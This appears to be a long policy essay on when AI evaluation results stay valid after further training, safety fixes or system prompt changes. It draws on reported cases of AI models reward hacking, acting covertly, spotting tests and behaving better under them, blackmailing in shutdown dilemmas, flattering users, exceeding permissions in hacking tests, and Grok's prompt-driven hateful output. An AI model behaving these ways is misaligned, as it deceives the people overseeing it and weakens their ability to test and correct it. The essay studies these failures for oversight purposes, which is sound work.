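In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from 2024, on one mathematics problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well. The model could already do every step of it except the final cube root, and the answer marked correct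 in the data was slightly wrong. It seems unlikely that the model learned much mathematics from that problem.

Much of the improvement was in presentation. The untrained model put its answer in the required box only 60% of the time, and rewarding it for using the box, whether or not the answer was right, brought the score to about 65%. Showing the larger 7-billion-weight version the sail problem and its solution in the prompt raised its score from 51.0% to 75.4% with no training, compared with 79.2% after training on the same problem. A version of the small model that had already been through ordinary post-training rose only from 73.4% to 74.6% after training on the single problem.

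So a tester who had tried a few good prompts on the 7-billion-weight model would have found most of what the training later brought out. If the objection holds in general, a capability result based on strong elicitation should stay fairly accurate after further reinforcement learning, because the testers have already measured what the training will make routine. A result based on one plain attempt per question should be less reliable after the training, because it measures how often an ability appears, and the training changes that.

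Testers can rarely elicit this strongly. Counting the best of 200 attempts works for a hacking exercise, where the model either retrieves the secret file or doesn't. It works much less well for advice on growing a pathogen, because someone would have to judge 200 sets of instructions, perhaps in a laboratory. Rare successes on long tasks are also expensive to find. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. Kimi K2.7 Code solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 before its extra training and about five afterwards. With only one attempt at each task, testers can't tell from the zero whether the model lacked the ability or seldom showed it.

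Even if training only makes existing abilities more reliable, that can matter a great deal for safety. A novice who wants to build a weapon cannot pick out the good answer among 200 as an expert can, so a model that gets it right the first time is far more useful to that person. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the objection itself, arguing that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it did not have before.

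### When the reward is slightly wrong

Reinforcement learning may reward behaviour the developer did not want. Zhang and colleagues audited a collection of programming tasks and found that 55% of the tasks they judged had a hidden test that rejected some correct solutions. Even on the tasks that survived the audit, at least 26% of the solutions that passed were wrong. In one task, 30 of 40 attempts did what the user had asked and earned no reward, while the only attempt that earned one went beyond the request. A developer worried about a model exceeding its instructions would not want to train it on that task.

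A flawed reward doesn't always make behaviour worse. In Zhang and colleagues' short runs, the share of passing solutions that were wrong stayed about the same. The greater danger is that the model learns to cheat deliberately. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked such reward hacking to emergent misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its real production environments, and that those that discovered how to cheat went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

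Anthropic reported success with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions allow cheating so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with disobedience. Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the findings outside Anthropic's production environments and had less success with this remedy. A prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the highest average rate of misalignment. However, as a reader commented on their post, the rates were low on all but one of the tests and the margins of error were wide, so this is weak evidence against the remedy.

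Later models show how much propensities can change between successive versions. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during hacking tests because a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository while insisting in its reasoning, despite considerable evidence, that the internet it could see was simulated. When Anthropic recreated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

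Anthropic found no single cause. This kind of biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, and adding tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced it. Anthropic suspects that changes like this explain the improvement. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so a reassuring propensity result may be doubtful even for the model tested.

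### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a model that passed its tests after further training and still went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had already released five major updates to the model since May 2024, each with new post-training, and expected this one to be fairly subtle.

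The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the signals OpenAI already combined, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (excessive eagerness to please the user).

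An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in the mix could do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.95. The honest answer gets a slightly higher total reward if approval counts for 30% of it, but the flattering answer gets more if approval counts for 35%. A method like DeepSeek's, which compares answers with one another, would then start training the model toward the flattering answer instead of the honest one.

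The new version generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, programming, chat performance and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version. But the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting whether the model had learned to seek approval. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

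Some expert testers who talked to the model had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later admitted that this "was the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a passage of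 the first statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025).

Afterwards, OpenAI said that issues such as deception, hallucination and personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and planned to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

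### Which conclusions to doubt

Larch's propensity result, 4 breaches of permission in 1,000 office tasks, is the hardest to defend after the training in week 2, because the new rewards may have made the model more or less likely to commit such breaches. Repeating the same 1,000 tasks would help, but the GPT-4o case suggests that the developer should also consider what behavior the new rewards might encourage and write tests for it.

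The capability result is also in doubt, mainly because the true score may now be higher. Gains of 10 to 15 points, like the larger ones in the programming studies, would raise Larch's biology score from 31 to just below the threshold of 50. The old result would be more reliable if the testers had allowed many attempts and still measured 31, or if the new training had closely resembled earlier rounds that had stopped producing gains. To repeat the test, the developer would need to make a new helpful-only version, because the old one was made from the week 1 weights.

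The results from week 1's 200 hours of attacks are also in doubt, because the training changed the weights that produce Larch's refusals. A separate output filter works as before but may have more outputs to block.

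## Can changes made for safety be exempted from retesting?

In week 3, Larch's developer trained the model to refuse the requests that had got past its safeguards in week 1. If every change to the weights required new tests, this repair would face the same delay as a week of training on hacking. Exempting changes made for safety would avoid that delay. There is a fairly good case for a narrow exemption that lets the developer keep capability results after pure refusal training. A general exemption is not justified, because training intended to make a model safer often achieves less than the developer's tests indicate and can also have unintended effects.

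### The case for an exemption

Refusal training shows the model harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. None of the answers contains a recipe for a toxin, so the model has little chance to learn one. Bowen and colleagues did the reverse, fine-tuning Llama 3, a family of open models from 2024, to stop refusing. The models refused much less but did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. This is some evidence that removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge intact, and adding them probably does too.

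The developer may also have measured the worst case already. Larch's biology score of 31 came from a helpful-only version, so it estimates what people could get from the model if they defeated every refusal. If the public version is trained to refuse more, its users should get even less from it. If the developer was willing in week 1 to release a model with a worst-case score of 31, the refusal training gives it no reason to change its mind.

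The most persuasive argument for an exemption is that retesting delays the fix, leaving the public to use a version the developer already knows is faulty. If 20 people a day were using a jailbreak to get dangerous answers from a model already on sale, two weeks of testing would allow 280 more successful attacks, all to rule out a side effect that may not exist. Mandatory retesting would also give developers a reason to save up fixes and release them together, or to skip minor ones.

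The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted a similar argument for medical devices. The makers of many devices need FDA clearance before they sell a significantly changed version. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other impact on the device, probably doesn't need a new clearance. The FDA still expects the maker to check that the change has no other impact.

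### A motive is not an effect

Whether the old test results still apply depends on what a change did to the model, not on why the developer made it. For instance, the extra training for Kimi K2.7 Code taught it to check its work. A developer could honestly call that a safety measure, since a model that checks its work is less likely to present a broken program as finished. But the same training made the model much better at command-line tasks, some of which involve security.

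The FDA's exemption depends only partly on motive, because the change must also have no other impact. In the same guidance, the FDA advises that a change intended to reduce a known risk probably needs a new clearance, because a significant effect counts whether it is good or bad. The FDA also expects more side effects in software without clear boundaries between its parts, and a language model's weights have hardly any such boundaries.

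Developers often train for safety and capability together. Bowen and colleagues point out that a company may post-train a model for several goals at once, including refusal, so no version from just before the safeguards exists. The company then has to make a helpful-only version for the tests. Suppose 5% of the examples in a run teach refusals and 95% teach programming. Calling this a safety run would exempt the programming training from retesting too, and the ceiling from week 1 would no longer apply, because the old helpful-only version never had that training.

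The same safety data can affect different models differently, even if the data set is devoted entirely to safety. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied alignment fine-tuning, which trains a model to act as its developer intends. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values if the researchers had earlier trained them on different documents about how they should behave. A regulator therefore couldn't safely exempt every model trained on approved safety data from retesting.

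### Fewer covert actions, more awareness of tests

Safety training can also affect how well the tests work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran an experiment with OpenAI to reduce *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the experiment. The two organisations counted *covert actions*, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

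The researchers began with o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of that year that reason in writing before they answer. They wrote a short set of rules that forbade covert actions and strategic deception. Under the rules, a model had to treat any doubtful action as a violation, and to refuse and alert someone if it couldn't comply. The researchers then trained the models to reason about these rules before acting, in a narrow set of situations where secretly breaking a rule would be advantageous. Other researchers independently built the 26 evaluations used for testing, which included more than 180 environments.

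| Share of test samples | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model takes a covert action | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Model's written reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

A thirtyfold drop in situations unlike those used in training is a very good result, but the second row makes it harder to interpret. The researchers edited o3's reasoning to find out whether awareness of a test affected its behaviour. Covert actions became more common when they deleted thoughts about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models noticing the tests.

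The figures give a rough limit on how much of the fall in covert actions awareness could explain. In o3, stated awareness rose by 2.2 percentage points while covert actions fell by 12.6, so most of the fall would remain unexplained even if every new case of awareness had prevented a covert action. In o4-mini, awareness rose by 4.6 points and covert actions fell by 8.4, so awareness could explain a little over half of the fall. The true share could be larger for both models, because the researchers could count only the awareness that the models stated.

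OpenAI also measured deception in ordinary conversations, where a model might claim to have fixed code that was still broken. Here the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and it did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the models behaved better when they suspected they were being tested.

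Results from a later model strengthened this suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes this to the model having become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic researchers subtracted the direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition. The misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%, even though the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested.

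Testers also can't rely on models to keep writing down their suspicions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes work by the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Penalising a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

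The researchers also compared an early and a late snapshot from an experimental OpenAI reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, a much larger increase than safety training caused, so safety training is not the main cause. Whatever the cause, once a model recognises tests more often, a low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence than the same rate was before.

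Later training can also weaken the effects of safety training. When the researchers gave o4-mini more capability training after its safety training, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. This was still far below the original 8.7%, but the model had begun to follow the rules slightly less strictly. Apollo Research concluded that developers should always check how safety training interacts with the rest of training, a step that an exemption would let them skip.

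### Passing the test that prompted the fix

Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people suggest that the natural check after a safety fix, rerunning the test that revealed the fault, can be badly misleading.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three kinds of dilemma, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

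| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

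The models in the last two rows look equally safe, but they behaved differently on a separate, broader audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Training on the advice data produced the best overall audit result, although that data looked much less like the tests. In its examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it.

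Anthropic had already tried the less successful approach on a real product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later scored 0% and then 8%. Anthropic trained the model on dilemmas similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the later methods.

Larch's developer is in the same position in week 3. It trained the model on the requests that got through in week 1, so a test with those requests will almost certainly give good results. Only attacks that the training did not cover can show whether Larch has become harder to jailbreak.

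A description of the data wouldn't have revealed the difference either. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The trained model misbehaved about 1% of the time with the rewriting step and 19% of the time without it. An official comparing descriptions of the two data sets would have seen the same purpose, the same questions and well-meaning answers in both.

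Safety training can also improve behavior it doesn't directly address. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't written to address blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. These results are encouraging for safety training, but they do little to support exempting it from retesting, because some of the effects surprised the people who designed the training. The experiments also used Anthropic's own tests, mostly on its small and medium-sized models, and other companies might get different results.

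Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that good behaviour can carry over to new situations if the data is right, since Lindsey's judgement is that developers often fail to achieve this.

Most of this evidence concerns safety training that did less than it seemed to, and little of it shows training that backfired. If a fix works, a developer that skips retesting and keeps the old, worse figure for misbehaviour errs on the side of caution. The danger is greater when the developer claims an improvement based only on the test it trained for, and then relaxes some other protection.

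### Results from before and after the safeguards

A single score often can't show what a safety change did. Suppose the public version of Larch solves 3 of the 100 biology problems in both week 1 and week 6 because it refuses most of them. The helpful-only score may not have changed, or it may have risen from 31 to 55, and a developer who tests only the public version couldn't tell which. If it has risen, the first person to find a new jailbreak would get a far more dangerous model than the developer thinks it has. The helpful-only score alone would show the rise in ability, but not whether the refusal training worked.

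In 2025 few companies published test results from both before and after safeguards were added. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI did so for o1. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic published results from a "low-refusal" version, a term it did not define, but none with safeguards in place. Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. Meta included one vague sentence about chemical and biological weapons for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. Some companies' reporting has improved since then. For example, the system card for Mythos 5.1 includes results from both a helpful-only version and the final one.

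Bowen and colleagues also tested four models from 2024 to show why both numbers matter. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost never refused them. They then had an AI model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests like those a would-be weapon-maker might send, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

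One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument that its model is safe, either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that the other argument is still useful for planning, because the company will depend on its models' refusals once a future model can do something dangerous.

Whether a safety change can be exempted depends on which argument the release relied on. Larch scored 31, well below its developer's threshold of 50, so the developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and refusal training does not affect that argument. If Larch had scored 55, the developer would have had to rely on refusals and filters. The refusal training in week 3 would then have changed a safeguard that the release depended on, so exempting it would have made no sense.

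Some safety changes aim to reduce capability itself. In *unlearning*, a developer trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to write malicious software. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined open models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a lower score after unlearning may understate what the model can do. Until testers have tried hard to recover the knowledge, the score from before unlearning is the safer estimate.

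### Narrower exemptions

The best of the intermediate proposals exempts only capability tests. After refusal training, the developer keeps the helpful-only results but repeats the tests of propensity and safeguards. This works if the refusal training was a separate run, its data contained no technical lessons, and no other change has already put the capability results in doubt. Larch does not meet the last condition, because the reinforcement learning in week 2 came between the biology test and the refusal training. Had the developer tested biology at the end of week 2, it could have kept that result through week 3.

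Exempting only separate safety runs would discourage developers from interleaving safety training with capability training, even though interleaving may be the better method. Apollo Research suggests that it may make sense to interleave the two so that later training doesn't undo the effects of earlier training, though this remains an open question.

Another proposal is to exempt the fix for a limited period. The developer could release it at once and finish the tests within, say, 14 days. That answers the objection about delay, at least for a model on the company's own servers, where the company can withdraw a bad version. It doesn't suit published weights, which can't be recalled. Serious problems can also arise before the 14 days are over, as they did within a weekend with the faulty GPT-4o update.

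The deadline would need careful drafting, because if every new fix reset it, a developer that issued one every ten days would never have to finish a test. The FDA avoids a similar problem by having makers compare each changed device with the last version the agency cleared, so that small changes can add up to a significant one. The equivalent for Larch would be to compare each new version with the assessed model from week 1.

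An urgent fix doesn't always require training. Larch's developer could block a newly discovered jailbreak the same day with an output filter, which would leave the weights unchanged, and then train and test a more durable repair at the usual pace. The filter might miss variants of the attack, but it would make waiting for the repair less risky and so reduce the need for an exemption.

The remaining proposal is a short screening battery, with full retesting only if something looks wrong. Multiple-choice questions like those in Bowen and colleagues' study would make an easy first check on capability, since the developer could run them on the public version without first making a new helpful-only version. But they would not detect gains in long practical tasks.

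Rare misbehaviour is harder to screen for. In week 1, Larch exceeded its permissions in 4 of 1,000 office tasks. Suppose the refusal training tripled that rate. If the developer reran only 200 tasks and flagged a change at three or more breaches, it would detect the increase about 43% of the time. If it reran all 1,000 and flagged a change at eight or more, it would detect the increase about 91% of the time. The false alarm rate would be about 5% either way. The office tasks are simulated and probably cheap to run, so the developer would do better to repeat them in full and save time on the expensive human studies.

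A screen also has to include tests that nobody used in designing the fix. A developer could withhold some tests from the people who prepare the training data, and replace those tests once a fault they reveal has led to new training. Otherwise the screen will gradually become another set of dilemmas that the model has learned to pass.

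## Is a model with a new system prompt a different model?

A new system prompt does not change a model's weights, so it cannot teach the model anything lasting. A model with a new prompt is the same model for most capability results, but it can be a very different one for results about propensities and safeguards. In July 2025, xAI found that a few added lines of instructions had led its chatbot Grok to praise Hitler.

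### How the instructions work

The probability that a model gives an answer y depends on its weights θ and on all the text before the answer, written P(y | s, x; θ), where s is the system prompt and x is the conversation so far. Training changes θ, while editing the system prompt changes s and can affect every word of the answer.

The model keeps no memory from one message to the next. Each time a user writes something, the company's software sends the model the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message as one long text, with markers that show where each part came from. Because the company stores the system prompt centrally, an edit reaches all users almost at once unless the company releases it in stages.

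The system prompt gets its authority mostly from training, not from coming first in the text. Developers train their models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt outranks the user's requests, and both outrank text that the model finds in a web page or a document. xAI's safety framework (2025) includes such training and describes system prompts as "high-priority instructions". A shop's chatbot should therefore keep following its system prompt even if a user tells it to ignore its instructions. But training only makes models tend to follow the hierarchy, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) notes, citing earlier tests, that they often break it. Making a model obey its system prompt more faithfully also increases the damage a bad prompt can do.

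### Grok in May and July 2025

Besides its chat site and developer interface, xAI runs a bot on the social network X that replies when someone types "@grok" in a post. Both incidents involved this bot.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, according to an xAI post reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values, according to IT-Online. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes. In February, another edit had briefly stopped Grok from naming Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, as a prominent spreader of misinformation. xAI blamed that edit on an employee who had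 come from OpenAI.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to set up a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock. It already had a review process in May, but whoever made the edit got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out.

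The July incident was worse, and it happened without anyone evading a review. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated software that prepares the bot's input. According to xAI's full statement, copied on the unofficial site *Groks instructies*, the update unexpectedly added eleven lines of old, discarded instructions to the prompt. Grok then praised Hitler as an effective leader, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

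To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what changed. It blamed three of the eleven lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One was an instruction to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

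When a thread was full of hate speech, the last two lines led Grok to match it. xAI found that Grok was following the earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A reviewer could easily have approved the two lines beforehand, because they could have come from any company's style guide.

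xAI had tested the bot before release. By its account, it first tests a new model alone, then tests it again as the @grok bot, with the bot's own prompt and tools, on the kinds of people who use X. The July update changed the prompt after those tests, so the released configuration was no longer the assessed one. xAI also stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying model and that no other service using Grok was affected. This is good evidence that the instructions were to blame, and that a problem with one prompt need not spread to other products built on the same weights.

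It is not certain which instructions mattered most. According to PolitiFact, xAI had deliberately edited the published prompt over the preceding weekend, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Some press accounts blame that edit. xAI's ablations point instead to the lines added by obsolete code, though the company had a reason to prefer that explanation to one involving a deliberate change.

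Afterwards, xAI deleted the added lines, replayed the posts that had triggered the fault, and introduced more monitoring and checks before release. A week later, Willison reported xAI's explanation of another fault, in the new Grok 4 model. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name. xAI edited the prompt again. Restoring an old prompt takes minutes, but it doesn't remove what the chatbot has already published, and a chatbot that searches the web may find those posts.

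### The same weights under different prompts

New York Times reporters later put 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey to Grok through its developer interface, repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok avoided answering under the May 16 prompt but named the left under the July 6 prompt.

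By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If xAI meant to push Grok to the right, as the Times concluded, the edits had the opposite effect on many answers. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

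Gupta and Tanwisuth ran a larger and more systematic comparison in November 2026. They wrote system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests, and made three versions of each: vague, explicit, and explicit with a rule for doubtful cases. They sent the same requests to 13 models under each prompt and sorted about 2.4 million responses into six kinds of behaviour.

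| Priority in the system prompt | Behaviour counted | Under the other prompts | Under this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly when safe | Complies | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refuse unsafe requests | Refuses | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Ask when the request is unclear | Asks for clarification | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Offer safe alternatives | Gives limited, safe help | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Put higher-ranking instructions first | Defers to them | 1.3% | 9.1% |

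Each prompt made the intended behaviour more common, but none guaranteed it.

The researchers also asked whether a prompt makes a model better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or just makes it refuse more of everything. They borrowed two measures from the psychology of perception. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

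d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better, while a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

The prompts mostly changed c, which measures a model's bias towards answering. It averaged 0.55 under prompts to answer and 0.30 under prompts to refuse, and was lower under prompts to refuse in all 13 models. More explicit instructions also lowered it. The value of d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, stayed near 2.4 however explicit the prompt was, and its differences between the eight priorities were small and inconsistent. A model with a d′ of 2.4 would refuse about 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones under the prompts to answer, and 82% and 7% under the prompts to refuse.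 A developer who saw only the refusal rates for unsafe requests would mistake what was mainly an increase in caution for an improvement in recognising danger.

Differences between models were much larger than differences between prompts on both measures, so in this sense, rewriting a model's system prompt changes it less than replacing the model does. I would treat the sizes of these differences as rough, because a small AI model did most of the sorting, and it agreed with a human rater on only 69% of the 105 responses the human checked. The three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also each received only 28 to 30 requests. The prompts were sensible, each with one modest aim, so their average effect is weak evidence of how much harm a bad prompt could do.

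Adding ordinary text to a system prompt can also change a model's behavior. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested chatbots that should help with one subject and refuse requests about others, using system prompts that grew from one paragraph to eight. Accuracy within the subject hardly changed, and for the open model Llama 3.3 70B it stayed between 96% and 99%. Refusals of off-topic requests varied far more. Longer prompts tended to improve them up to a point, after which the benefit could level off or reverse. A developer that tested only accuracy within the subject would have missed nearly all of this variation.

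A prompt edit can also reduce task success without making the weights less capable. In April 2026, to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy, Anthropic instructed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and keep most final answers under 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran broader tests while removing lines from the prompt one by one, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. Customers who used the models through the developer interface never had it.

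A three per cent loss is small, and for a dangerous capability it would be welcome. But changing the prompt can also increase a capability. The earlier experiment with the sail problem showed that a well-chosen prompt can bring out much of what further training would. So if testers used only the product's old prompt, their capability result partly reflects that prompt.

### When the prompt is the safeguard

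A system prompt edit that makes a chatbot terse or rude is easy to see, but one that removes a safety instruction may go unnoticed until someone asks for something dangerous.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a model that relied heavily on such instructions. xAI put its policy on refusals into the system prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks, and found that the model reasoned about the policy and refused far more harmful requests. For deception and political bias, the prompt was xAI's primary safeguard. With it in place, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's main test, even under attack, though it still carried out 14% of the malicious tasks in a test of work with tools.

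The honesty result was closer to xAI's limit for release. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie, Grok 4 with its system prompt was dishonest on 43% of questions. In the framework it published that December, xAI set the limit at 50%. xAI reported that the prompt sharply reduced deception but published no figure for the model without the prompt. An edit that raised dishonesty by seven percentage points would have put Grok 4 at the limit, and deleting the honesty instruction might well have done so.

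A developer can also train the policy into the weights. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons about the refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests. Refusals learned this way don't disappear when someone rewrites the prompt, but they are harder to fix quickly, and later training can weaken them. It seems sensible to use both methods and test the model without the prompt to learn how much each contributes.

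A model's prompt and weights are not fully separate, because models are also trained under system prompts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, created with a playful system prompt and with training that rewarded the style. The rewards happened to favour metaphors about goblins. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other conversations. The prompt seems to have caused most of that gap. But during training, mentions of goblins also rose without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it, although OpenAI had applied the rewards only when the prompt was present.

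OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which showed the same habit in Codex, the company's programming tool. OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to Codex, and also published a command that lets users remove the instruction and restore the goblin habit. If the habit had been dangerous, a test of Codex with the instruction in place would have falsely reassured anyone who used the same weights without it.

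Companies that build on a developer interface normally write their own system prompts, so xAI tested the developer version of Grok 4 against attacks placed in the system prompt, which ordinary users of the chat site couldn't edit. Scores can also differ between products when nobody is attacking. With safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 71% on a test of practical virology in the web version and 60% through the developer interface. Prompts and tools could both have contributed to the gap.

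### Publishing and checking edits

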